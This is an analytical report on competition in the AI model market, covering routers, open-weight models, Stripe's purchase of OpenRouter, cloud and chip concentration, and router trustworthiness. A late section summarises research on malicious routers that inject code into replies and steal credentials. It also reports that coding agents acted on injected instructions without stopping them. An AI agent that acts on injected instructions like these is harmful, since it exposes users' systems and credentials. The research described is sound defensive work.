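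Aubakirova and colleagues, whose OpenRouter data run to November 2025, also found only a weak relationship between a model's cost and its usage. But they compared different models, and expensive models are often better, so the comparison cannot show how customers would react if one model became more expensive. The investor Tunguz (2025) concluded from the study that closed providers had already won the customers who pay and didn't need to compete on price. Customers did change models often, with most models losing 60 to 70 percent of their users within a month.

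Fradkin studied how usage of existing models changed when new ones came out in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but usage of DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not obviously decline. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new usage without taking much from its rivals. Fradkin also found multi-homing in all four applications he examined, but if people use Claude for difficult code and Gemini for quick summaries, having access to both doesn't mean they would replace one with the other.

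Lisk also cites a 2025 working paper by Demirer and colleagues, who found that prices had fallen steeply while models remained distinct products, so falling prices alone don't mean customers treat models as interchangeable.

### The shift toward open models in 2026

These studies ended before open models became much more popular on routers. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by Tunguz, reports that by mid-2026 open models accounted for 69.1 percent of tokens among the models named in OpenRouter's rankings. Vercel, which runs a gateway for production applications, reports a similar change. The table combines Vercel's own figures, from *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), with the August figures reported in Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

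| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of other models relative to open ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 times |

By October open models' share of tokens had passed 70 percent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

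The last column follows from the other two. If open models have a share t of tokens and a share s of spending, other models cost

((1 − s) ÷ s) ÷ ((1 − t) ÷ t)

times as much per token. In August this was (0.86 ÷ 0.14) ÷ (0.44 ÷ 0.56), or about 7.8. Vercel values all usage at list prices, so the column doesn't reflect private discounts.

Open models had a much smaller share of spending than of tokens because they were cheap and because customers gave them different work. DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July at about a sixteenth of the average price. In coding, DeepSeek handled almost a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money. The pattern is similar on OpenRouter. Tunguz found that the six models behind most of the usage outside the state of the art cost 2.5 percent as much as Claude Fable 5 and performed about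 77 percent as well as the leading models. A customer might accept weaker performance at that price for sorting a million support messages, but perhaps not for an agent that edits a bank's software.

Closed providers could also lose share while selling more. In July, total tokens on Vercel grew by 59 percent and total spending by 37 percent. Spending on models outside Vercel's open group grew by roughly 30 percent, while their share of spending fell from about 96 to 91 percent. The open group contains only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so a little of this growth may have come from other open models.

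Google was the exception. Its share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 percent to a quarter. In July, most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, and the loss was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants. An open model seems to have been a good substitute for Google's, at least in these products.

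Customers are also beginning to use open models for work that commands higher prices. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, both designed for long agent tasks, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Their developers nevertheless accounted for over 90 percent of the growth in open models' share of spending in July. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a general index of ability, at 60 percent of the price. If customers come to see the gap as that small, the low cross-type elasticity in Lisk's data may already be out of date.

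#### How readily customers switch

Vercel's customers change models often. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks.

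Some of this movement is between models from the same provider. When a team replaces one version of Claude Opus with the next, Anthropic keeps the customer. Frequent switching supports the premise that customers can move easily, at least on a gateway, but a provider has reason to worry only about customers who move to another company.

A threat to leave carries little weight with a provider that can quickly replace the customers it loses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later a US export-control order forced the company to suspend it. When the model returned on 1 July, its daily usage on Vercel's gateway went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it. Most of the early users were probably just trying out a model that had been available for four days, so their absence proves little about loyalty, but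 other customers immediately made up for the lost usage.

### Why router traffic is a poor guide to the whole market

Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter carried between 0.3 and 1.06 percent of the market, depending on how they measured it. A large shift among router customers can therefore have little effect on the whole market. If routers carry 1 percent of all spending, and open models' share of that spending rises from 10 to 50 percent, open models gain only 0.4 percentage points of the whole market unless customers elsewhere also shift their spending.

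Customers elsewhere may well behave differently. People usually sign up for a router because they want to compare and switch models. The data leave out most ChatGPT subscribers and most companies that contract directly with Anthropic. Nagle and Yue argue that their sample therefore probably overstates the popularity of open models among paying customers. The sample also leaves out people who run open models on their own machines. That omission understates the use of open models, but nobody knows by how much because the size of the group is unknown.

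A few applications can also shift the totals. In the week before 11 April 2025, the coding tools Cline and Roo Code used about 546 billion tokens through OpenRouter, roughly 30 percent of all usage on a site then processing about 250 billion tokens a day. If the makers of one such tool changed its recommended model, market shares could change noticeably even though few customers had decided to switch.

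Data from outside the routers suggest a slower change. Among the payments company Ramp's business customers that bought any AI in July 2026, 6.1 percent paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5 percent in January (Fortune, 2026). This figure counts companies rather than dollars, and it could easily miss companies that run open models on a general cloud account. In November, Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, called all the existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The router data are consistent with a large shift in the wider market but cannot establish one.

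### Whether providers have held back

None of this directly shows whether providers charge less because customers could leave. Good evidence would be a provider cutting the price of an existing closed model soon after the release of a comparable open one, while not changing the prices of its models that have no open rival. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

A price cut alone does not show that open models restrain a provider, because the cost of running models keeps falling. In June 2025 OpenAI reduced the price of its o3 model by 80 percent and attributed the cut to more efficient software for serving the same model. Competition may still have influenced the decision, since a provider with rivals has more reason to pass its savings on to customers. But even a monopolist usually passes on part of a cost reduction, because a lower price brings in more business. Crediting open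 models with the cut would require knowing what OpenAI would have charged without them.

The option to leave shows little sign of restraining what providers charge for the most capable models. Providers seldom change a model's price after release. In Lisk's data, price changes to individual models accounted for only 0.02 percent of all the variation in price. Providers instead set a new price with each new model, and in 2026 it was often higher. On Vercel's gateway, the price per token of leading closed models rose by about 12 percent in June, after open models' share of tokens had nearly tripled in two months.

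The average price that customers paid fell by 13.6 percent in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2 percent in August. But Vercel calculated that the July average would have barely changed if customers had kept the same mix of models as in June. Customers saved money by moving work to cheaper models, not through price cuts by the providers they left. This saving is a benefit of being able to switch, but customers who stay with their provider don't receive it.

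If open models were pulling down the prices of closed ones, the gap between the two should shrink. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. But the margin of error for that trend runs from the gap narrowing by 23 percent a year to widening by 86 percent, so the result is weak evidence either way.

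The case that the option to leave restrains the large providers is stronger for their cheaper models. OpenAI's average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell in July to 58 percent of its June level, mostly because 85 percent of its added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family. Customers who want to save money can thus stay with OpenAI or Google and choose a smaller model. Both companies probably sell such models partly to avoid losing this business to DeepSeek, though they would have reasons to offer a cheap product even if no open models existed.

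Anthropic also gave way on terms in 2026, when it shelved its unpopular billing overhaul in June and cancelled a price increase for Claude Sonnet 5 in August. The June decision appears to involve both voice and exit in Hirschman's sense, because customers had complained and The Decoder linked the retreat to a coming price war with OpenAI. The rival was another closed provider, as one would expect from Lisk's estimates.

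Anthropic's sales suggest that open models had not yet limited what it could charge for its best work. Its share of spending on Vercel's gateway was 65 percent in both May and July, while total spending grew by 74 percent, so its sales there, at list prices, grew by about as much. Over June and July, its average price per token rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all other developers, partly because Fable 5 came back. Anthropic might have charged more without open competitors. But its customers on the gateway could switch to much cheaper models in the same list by changing one line of code. They still spent most of their money on Anthropic's models, which suggests that they didn't consider the cheaper ones good enough for this work.

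## How concentration returns in routers, clouds and chips

A customer who leaves a large provider for a router or a company that hosts open models depends instead on the new company and its suppliers. Critics can therefore object that these alternatives only move the dependence to another layer.

The objection is strongest when several alternatives share a supplier. Suppose a company uses two hosts, each of which is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 percent of the time. If both rent servers in a data centre that fails 0.5 percent of the time, they are down together at least fifty times as often. In general,

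chance that all alternatives fail ≥ chance that a supplier they all share fails

so a third host in the same data centre would not solve the problem. The same reasoning applies to a price increase or a ban by the shared supplier.

Still, everyone who uses AI depends on somebody, and a new dependence can be much weaker than the old one. One can judge a layer by how many other firms could do the same job, how quickly a user could switch to one, and whether the firm providing it has a stake in a choice it is supposed to make neutrally. The last criterion is especially important for routers, because customers rely on them to choose models.

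### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

OpenRouter, which calls itself the largest model marketplace, was a 90-person start-up when it agreed to be acquired in 2026. Its investors already included companies with interests in AI. SiliconANGLE reported that in May, CapitalG, a venture arm of Google's parent Alphabet, led a $113 million funding round that valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion, and that Nvidia's venture arm also took part.

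On 19 August the payments company Stripe announced that it would buy OpenRouter. Neither company disclosed the price. Three days earlier, Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) had put it above $7 billion. *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more* (Dina, 2026) cites later reports of $7.5 billion in the *New York Times* and more than $8 billion, mostly in stock, in Axios. Both of these later figures are about six times OpenRouter's valuation in May.

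OpenRouter's revenue was running at about $50 million a year in March, so $7.5 billion would be 150 times that. Revenue had more than doubled since the end of 2025. We can't tell from the price alone whether Stripe would be paying for that growth, for the chance to sell its other services to OpenRouter's customers, or for the chance to charge them more once they find it hard to leave.

When it announced the sale, OpenRouter said it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) later reported 210 trillion tokens for the week ending 22 November, or 30 trillion a day, 29 times the volume a year earlier. OpenRouter's share of the market was about 1 percent or less in 2025 and may still be modest despite this growth.

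Stripe (2026) announced the deal's completion on 10 November, almost twelve weeks after the agreement. US law requires the parties to certain mergers to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, as the FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) explains. A purchase of this size would normally fall under that rule, so US officials were probably notified. No competition authority has announced an in-depth review. Merger reviews tend to focus on companies that compete with each other, and Stripe had a product for billing tokens but no comparable marketplace.

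Customers have seen little change so far. OpenRouter promised to keep its name, product and roadmap, and to treat all models equally under a commitment that "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company". In November Stripe still described OpenRouter as neutral, and said it would combine OpenRouter's model selection with its pricing and billing tools so that businesses could compare a task's revenue with its cost. The promise of neutrality has no outside check, and less than a month of joint ownership is too short to test it.

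### How a router could favour some hosts

A router's most direct source of power is its default. OpenRouter chooses the host unless the customer gives other instructions, such as putting speed first. A default can be valuable even when it is easy to change. In *United States v. Google* (2024), a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying for default placement in browsers and on phones. Google spent more than $26 billion on these deals in 2021, although users could switch search engines in their settings.

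Outsiders could check OpenRouter's older routing rule fairly easily, because its documentation gave the inverse-square formula. With hosts at $1, $2 and $3, the cheapest should receive about 735 of 1,000 separate requests, give or take 14 by chance. A tester who counted only 650 would have strong evidence that OpenRouter was not following its formula. The current rule probably serves customers better, but it also weighs measurements such as speed, which change from minute to minute, so an outsider no longer knows what count to expect.

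The way a router earns money can also give it a reason to favor some hosts. OpenRouter charges a 5.5 percent fee, so it earns slightly more when customers spend more. Suppose host A charges $1.00 per million tokens and host B charges $1.20 for the same service. The router earns 5.5 cents if it chooses A and 6.6 cents if it chooses B. If B also secretly pays the router 5 cents per million tokens, the router earns 11.6 cents, about twice as much as from A, while the customer pays 21 cents more, including the fee. There is no evidence that OpenRouter accepts such payments, which would break its promise that only the user's interests determine routing. But a customer who sees only the final bill would have trouble detecting them.

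Rankings influence customers before any request reaches the router. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* orders models by the number of tokens they process, and a high position may lead more people to try a model. In early December a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was ninth, with 4.56 trillion tokens in a week. A developer can evidently rank highly by offering a model for free, without any help from the router. A router that owned a competing product could favour it directly. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for displaying its own shopping service more prominently than rival ones, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

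Neither OpenRouter nor Stripe sells a leading model, so they have less reason for this kind of self-preference than a provider that routes requests among its own models. Their interests could still conflict with a customer's. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) points out that Stripe now serves both buyers and sellers of AI models, since it also handles payments for companies that sell them. A large provider could threaten to move its payments business elsewhere unless OpenRouter favored its models. OpenRouter's commitment to equal treatment also covers add-on services such as web search, and it would be more tempted to break that commitment if it offered such services itself.

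Stripe also gains information through Metronome, a usage-metering and billing company it bought in January 2026. Forrester, a consultancy, expects the combined businesses to be able to see which models customers use, for what work and at what cost, and how those choices change. A company with this information could spot a profitable service early and copy it, or learn how much a particular customer would pay before switching. The information would be useful even without the text of anyone's requests.

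### How easily customers could replace a router

In *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, Albergotti (2026) argues that routing could become a commodity, which customers buy mainly on price because suppliers offer much the same service. Many companies can build a router if it only has to find the cheapest model that is good, fast and reliable enough. Albergotti thinks this could suit Stripe, which would let OpenRouter focus on customer relationships instead of the profit on each request.

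Other evidence supports the claim that routers are replaceable. Vercel already runs a competing gateway, and the payments company Ramp launched its own routing service, Router.com, on the day Stripe announced the purchase. A newcomer may not need a clever way to select models either, because none of the commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested did better than random choice. A rival that offered the same models at a lower fee could therefore be just as useful.

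The commodity argument is less reassuring for independent routers. If Stripe can make its money from payments, it can afford to run OpenRouter at little or no profit. A router with no other business cannot match that for long. Customers would pay less at first but might later have fewer routers to choose from.

An organisation can also run its own gateway, such as LiteLLM. Whether this saves money depends mostly on scale. A team that buys $5,000 of OpenRouter credit a month pays a fee of $275, which would pay for only a few hours of an engineer's time. A company that buys $500,000 a month pays $27,500, enough to employ someone to maintain a gateway. The largest customers therefore have the most reason to leave if OpenRouter raises its fee. The risk of losing them protects smaller customers only as long as everyone pays the same rate.

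A company that replaces OpenRouter with its own gateway has to open accounts and agree terms with each host, but it could start with three or four and add more later. Leaving OpenRouter would be harder for hosts. A new host without a sales team may get most of its customers through OpenRouter, and it cannot take them with it if it leaves because OpenRouter demands a larger share of its revenue or lists it less prominently. A router may therefore gain power over hosts even while its users remain free to leave. Users would notice this only indirectly, through higher prices or fewer hosts.

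OpenRouter gives users many alternatives and lets them switch quickly. Its stake in routing decisions is harder to assess, and outsiders have less to check under the current formula.

### Rented servers and the large clouds

Hosts need cloud providers, as do companies that self-host on rented servers. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. These three shares contribute 1,410 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The many smaller firms add little, so the market was moderately concentrated by the US Justice Department's standard.

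National markets can be more concentrated. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in the final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of UK customers' spending. Those two shares alone add between 1,800 and 3,200 to the index. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched cloud provider each year. The CMA's inquiry group blamed fees for moving data out, technical differences between clouds, and the terms on which Microsoft licensed its software for use on rival clouds. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose special rules on them.

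In the US, the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The developers had committed to spend much of the money invested in them on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers, and could give those providers sensitive information about companies they also compete with. A customer who moves from one closed model provider to another may therefore still be paying one of the same three cloud companies.

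From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will prohibit cloud companies from charging customers for switching away. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the stricter rules of the Digital Markets Act.

A company that self-hosts an open model can usually move the model more easily than the CMA's figure suggests, but its other data are harder to move. Moving 500 terabytes of documents out of the old cloud at 5 cents per gigabyte would cost $25,000, and the applications that use them may need rebuilding. The company could leave the documents where they are and rent only the model's server from a smaller company such as Lambda, but requests would then have to travel between the two providers.

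Chip rental prices are also becoming easier to compare. Forrester reported in August that the exchange operator CME planned to launch futures (contracts on a later price) tied to the hourly cost of renting AI chips. These would let companies protect themselves against rising rental prices but would not increase the supply of chips.

The large clouds have a stake in which models their customers choose, because they sell their own. Amazon sells its Ergo model alongside those of other developers, and Google sells Gemini. Corrigan uses AT&T to show how a company may hold back a new product that threatens its main business. AT&T's research laboratory invented the answering machine, but the company held it back for fear of harming its telephone business. Amazon cannot hold back an open-weight model this way, because other hosts can offer it, but it can still give its own model the best chips, the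 lowest price or the most visible place in its catalogue.

### Chips

The chip market is more concentrated than the cloud market. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that Nvidia made about 90% of data-centre graphics processor sales in 2024. That share alone puts the index above 8,000. The estimate leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is smaller.

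In December 2024, the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software divides work among processors. It concluded that Nvidia was probably dominant in the worldwide market for data-centre graphics processors. But it approved the purchase without conditions, because customers had other software options and Nvidia seemed unlikely to gain from making Run:ai's product incompatible with rival chips. The decision resembles the test for routers, since a company selling one layer was buying a tool that manages choices in the next.

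Nvidia's customers have some alternatives. Kimi K3 can run on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, according to its deployment guide, so someone who only wants to run that model can choose either. Switching is harder for a team that has written its own software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, because it may have to rewrite and retune that software for another chip. A customer who switches to AMD still depends on TSMC, which manufactures both companies' leading chips. Building a new chip factory takes years, so even a customer willing to pay more cannot quickly create another supplier.

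Nvidia also has interests in several other layers. It publishes open models, partly to increase demand for its chips, and has invested in OpenRouter. For now it has a reason to support many models and hosts, because nearly all of them use its products. It has less reason to support those that run mainly on other companies' chips.

### What a user of open weights still depends on

A company that runs an open model on a rented server does not need a router, and neither does a lawyer who runs a smaller one on a laptop. The developer cannot switch off either model, but the remaining suppliers have more power over one user than the other.

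| Supplier | Company with a rented server | Lawyer with a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Can raise the rent or close the account; the company can move if another cloud has chips | None |
| Chip designer | Affects the rent for as long as the company uses the server | Affects the price of the next laptop |
| Chip manufacturer | A shortage can raise rents at every cloud | A shortage can delay or raise the price of the next laptop |
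| Operating-system maker | Little power, because the company can use free software | Can change the system through updates |
| Model developer | Decides whether to publish a successor | Decides whether to publish a successor |

The company pays for computing continuously. If it rented sixteen chips for $163,000 a year, the earlier estimate, and rents doubled everywhere, it would pay another $163,000 a year once its contract ended. A long contract would postpone the increase but also make it harder to move to a cheaper cloud.

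The lawyer has already paid for the laptop, so higher chip prices make no difference until it needs replacing. But the data-centre boom can still affect owners of local hardware. A shortage of memory and storage raised the price of the Mac Studio in 2026, even for people who had never rented a server. The laptop also cannot run the largest models. If the lawyer sends the hardest questions to a host, that work depends on the host's cloud and chip suppliers.

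## Whether a router or host can be trusted with the traffic

When a lawyer's laptop sends a question directly to a host, encryption hides the text from everyone in between. If the question goes through a router, the router decrypts it, chooses a host, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. Eavesdroppers still can't read the exchange, but the router can read all of it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this includes the prompt, the results of any tools, passwords that appear in either, and the commands that a model sends back for an agent to run. A router needs some of this access because it has to read the model's name to pick a host and often translates requests from one company's format to another's.

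Customers may not know how many companies can read their text. Resellers buy access from other resellers, and the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a chain of four companies in which the customer chose only the first. The last company in the chain may not know who the customer is. According to *CacheProbe* (2026), OpenRouter normally signs in to hosts with its own shared credentials unless customers connect their own accounts. Shared credentials may give customers a little privacy from the host, but none from OpenRouter.

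Someone who uses a router or an outside host may want three things:

- confidentiality, so that nobody reads or keeps the text without permission;
- unaltered answers, so that what arrives is what the model wrote;
- the model they paid for, and not a cheaper one under the same name.

A service can provide one of these without the others. A router might deliver every answer intact while copying passwords in the traffic. Another might keep no records but send requests for Claude Opus to a cheaper model. Customers can test, at least roughly, for altered answers and substituted models, but testing the answers cannot reveal secret copying.

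### Malicious routers in the resale market

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often routers abuse their position. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They ran coding agents through each router in an isolated environment and planted credentials in the traffic, including keys to Amazon cloud accounts and to a cryptocurrency wallet, which they owned and monitored.

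| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the test wallet | 0 | 1 |

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, cite the same study as finding 18 routers that abused credentials. They probably added the router that emptied the wallet, which held less than $50, to the other 17.

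These counts are minimums. Two of the nine routers that inserted code did so only under particular conditions, so a short trial would have missed them. Other routers may insert code only under conditions that the researchers never met. The table would also miss a router that stored a credential to use months later.

About 2 percent of the 428 routers inserted code, but most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers used two open-source templates. The researchers did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, and they left out routers that serve large companies or accept customers only by invitation. A large router has a known owner, contracts and a reputation, while an anonymous seller can reopen under another name. OpenRouter could also read and alter traffic, but the 2 percent figure can't be used to estimate how likely it is to do so.

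The study also doesn't show that paying for a router makes it safer. One of the 28 paid routers was malicious. If those 28 were a random sample, the true share of malicious paid routers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 percent.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested a more conventional group of 20 resellers, all with English websites and most accepting cards or PayPal. They found no confirmed insertion of malicious code in 3,332 replies to requests for code and installation advice. But they sent single requests and ran none of the returned commands, so they would have missed a router that inserts code only when an agent is at work.

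Honest routers can also expose their customers by buying from careless suppliers. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, which soon became part of other people's supply chains. According to the blog post, the decoys received traffic from 440 coding sessions, containing 99 different credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking the user first. Those users probably didn't know their requests were passing through a stranger's server.

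An altered reply does the most damage when an agent acts on it. Fu and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into replies to four widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and none of the agents stopped them without additional safeguards. The simplest safeguard is to let the agent download and install software only from an approved list. In tests by Liu and colleagues, such a filter blocked every ordinary attack but none of the attacks designed to get past it, and it wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless commands.

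### What the LiteLLM compromise shows about self-run gateways

An organisation can avoid trusting an outside router by running its own gateway, but it must still trust the gateway's software. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the gateway software LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers use to install packages. Fu and colleagues, citing the research team at the software-security company Sonatype, report that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

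Sources disagree about how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues attribute the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a package from the wrong source. The blog post traces it to a PyPI publishing credential stolen through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. The second account fits better, because publishing new versions under LiteLLM's own name requires publishing rights.

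A gateway is an attractive target because it holds the keys to every provider its owner uses. In an August 2026 security advisory, LiteLLM's maintainers described another way to steal them. Any user with a valid login could make the gateway send its provider keys to a destination they chose. The maintainers had released fixes earlier that month.

These two incidents call for opposite update habits. A company that waits a few weeks before installing new versions has a good chance of avoiding a malicious release, because someone else will probably discover it first, but it also leaves any known flaw unpatched for those weeks. A company that replaces OpenRouter with its own gateway therefore needs someone to read the advisories and decide which updates are urgent.

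### How to check which model answered

A reply normally includes the name of the model that wrote it, but the router or host can put any name there. Customers who want evidence that the name is correct have to compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the named model.

#### Comparing probabilities

One approach compares the probabilities that two services assign to each possible next token. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, use it to measure endpoint fidelity, or how closely a host's answers match those of the model it says it is running. Their score is

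F(e) = 100 × (1 − KLsym(Pₑ ‖ P₁) ÷ Z)

where

- e is the endpoint, meaning one version of a model as one host offers it;
- Pₑ is the set of probabilities that the endpoint gives for the next token on 1,024 fixed prompts;
- P₁ is the same set from the developer's own service;
- KLsym is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart;
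- Z is a constant that sets the scale, which the researchers calibrated on separate data.

The divergence in one direction is KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x)), summed over all possible tokens x. The symmetrised version averages the two directions. Suppose the developer's service gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the host gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.044 in one direction and 0.037 in the other, which averages to about 0.041. If Z were 1, this token alone would give a score of 95.9.

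Gao and colleagues classify an endpoint as faithful if it scores at least 99.5, drifted if it scores between 95 and 99.5, and quantized or modified if it scores below 95. They compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The 13 that ran at 16 bits averaged 99.7. The other six, which were faster or 8-bit versions, averaged 92.1 and scored 9 points lower on a mathematics contest.

The researchers present this as a way to detect undisclosed quantization, but the hosts had labelled those six versions "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8". The result shows that the score can separate the two groups, but it doesn't show that any host was hiding something. The choice of reference, a 16-bit endpoint run by the chip company Cerebras, is also debatable. OpenAI published most of this model's weights at about 4 bits, so a 16-bit version isn't necessarily closer to the original.

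#### Comparing ranks

Many hosts don't reveal token probabilities, but if the model's weights are public, an auditor can use a rank-based test that needs only the host's text. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, generates, say, 99 replies to a prompt, and collects one reply from the host. The trusted copy then scores all 100 replies, for example by how probable it finds each one. If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 100. If its replies to many prompts cluster near the bottom, the host is probably running something else. This test doesn't work for closed models, because the auditor has no trusted copy to run.

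#### Comparing knowledge

For closed models, an auditor can use facts at the edge of what a model knows. Every good model knows the capital of France, and none reliably knows the population of a hamlet in 1870. In between are obscure facts on which a model gives the same answer each time, sometimes the same wrong answer, while other models answer differently. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, built a test from such questions, mostly about numbers:

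1. The auditor asks the official service for obscure facts and keeps the questions that it answers consistently.
2. The auditor asks the official service again and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers. From this count, the auditor calculates p₀, a cautious upper estimate of the rate at which the genuine model disagrees with itself.
3. The auditor puts the same n questions to the suspect service and counts the mismatches, k.

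The last step is to calculate how likely a genuine service would be to produce that many mismatches:

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

The test reports a difference if the result is below 5 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 questions, and the official service gave inconsistent answers to three of them (1.3 percent). That makes p₀ about 4.4 percent. A suspect service that answered all 224 questions would therefore fail with 16 or more mismatches.

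In trials with 16 known models, the test caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a dishonest seller money or trouble, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

The most tempting fraud is to replace a model with a cheaper related one in only some replies, and this is also among the hardest to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated partial substitution with a similar test of their own. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 5 in a quarter of replies, the test always detected it. When GPT-6 Luna replaced the related GPT-6 Astra in a quarter of replies, the test detected it only 4 percent of the time. Even with half of the replies replaced, it missed more than a fifth of cases.

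### What audits of resellers found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models without documenting where they get them, often to people in countries that the models' providers don't serve. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested three popular ones, which together offered 24 endpoints, using a method that identifies models from their characteristic replies.

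Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 46 percent, appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled a small open model from the GLM family. But in four of the eleven cases, the apparent substitute was newer or more expensive than the advertised model, as when a model sold as GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. A seller would gain little from such a swap, so some of these results may be identification errors or unannounced upgrades. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5 percent of substitutions.

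Fang and colleagues used their test on 28 endpoints from six resellers, and seven did not match their references, though two of these were close to the threshold. If all 28 had been genuine, the test should have flagged one or two at most on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. Six of the seven were Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the sample, while every endpoint for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed. On one service, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a different answer to 48 percent of the questions. Even this doesn't prove that the seller swapped the model, because a hidden instruction or a changed setting can also produce mismatches.

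Low prices are a weak warning sign. Wu and colleagues found at least one model that differed from the official version at seven of ten cheap services and at two of ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. When the researchers retested the services 11 to 18 days later, six differed again. One full-price service passed the first test, but in the second its version of GPT-6 Astra was 25 percentage points less accurate than the official one.

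Wu and colleagues also checked the bills. For one short question, OpenAI's service counted 36 input tokens, while one reseller counted 4,418. The reseller's charges matched its count to the cent, so the customer paid for the extra tokens, although most were billed at the lower rate for previously stored input. The reseller may have added a long hidden instruction to each request or simply inflated the count. The customer cannot tell which, and comparing price lists would not reveal either.

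#### Why the right model can give worse answers

All three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet on a set of medical examination questions, the official service answered 84 percent correctly, while the resellers answered about 37 percent correctly. On legal questions, the resellers were at least 40 percentage points behind.

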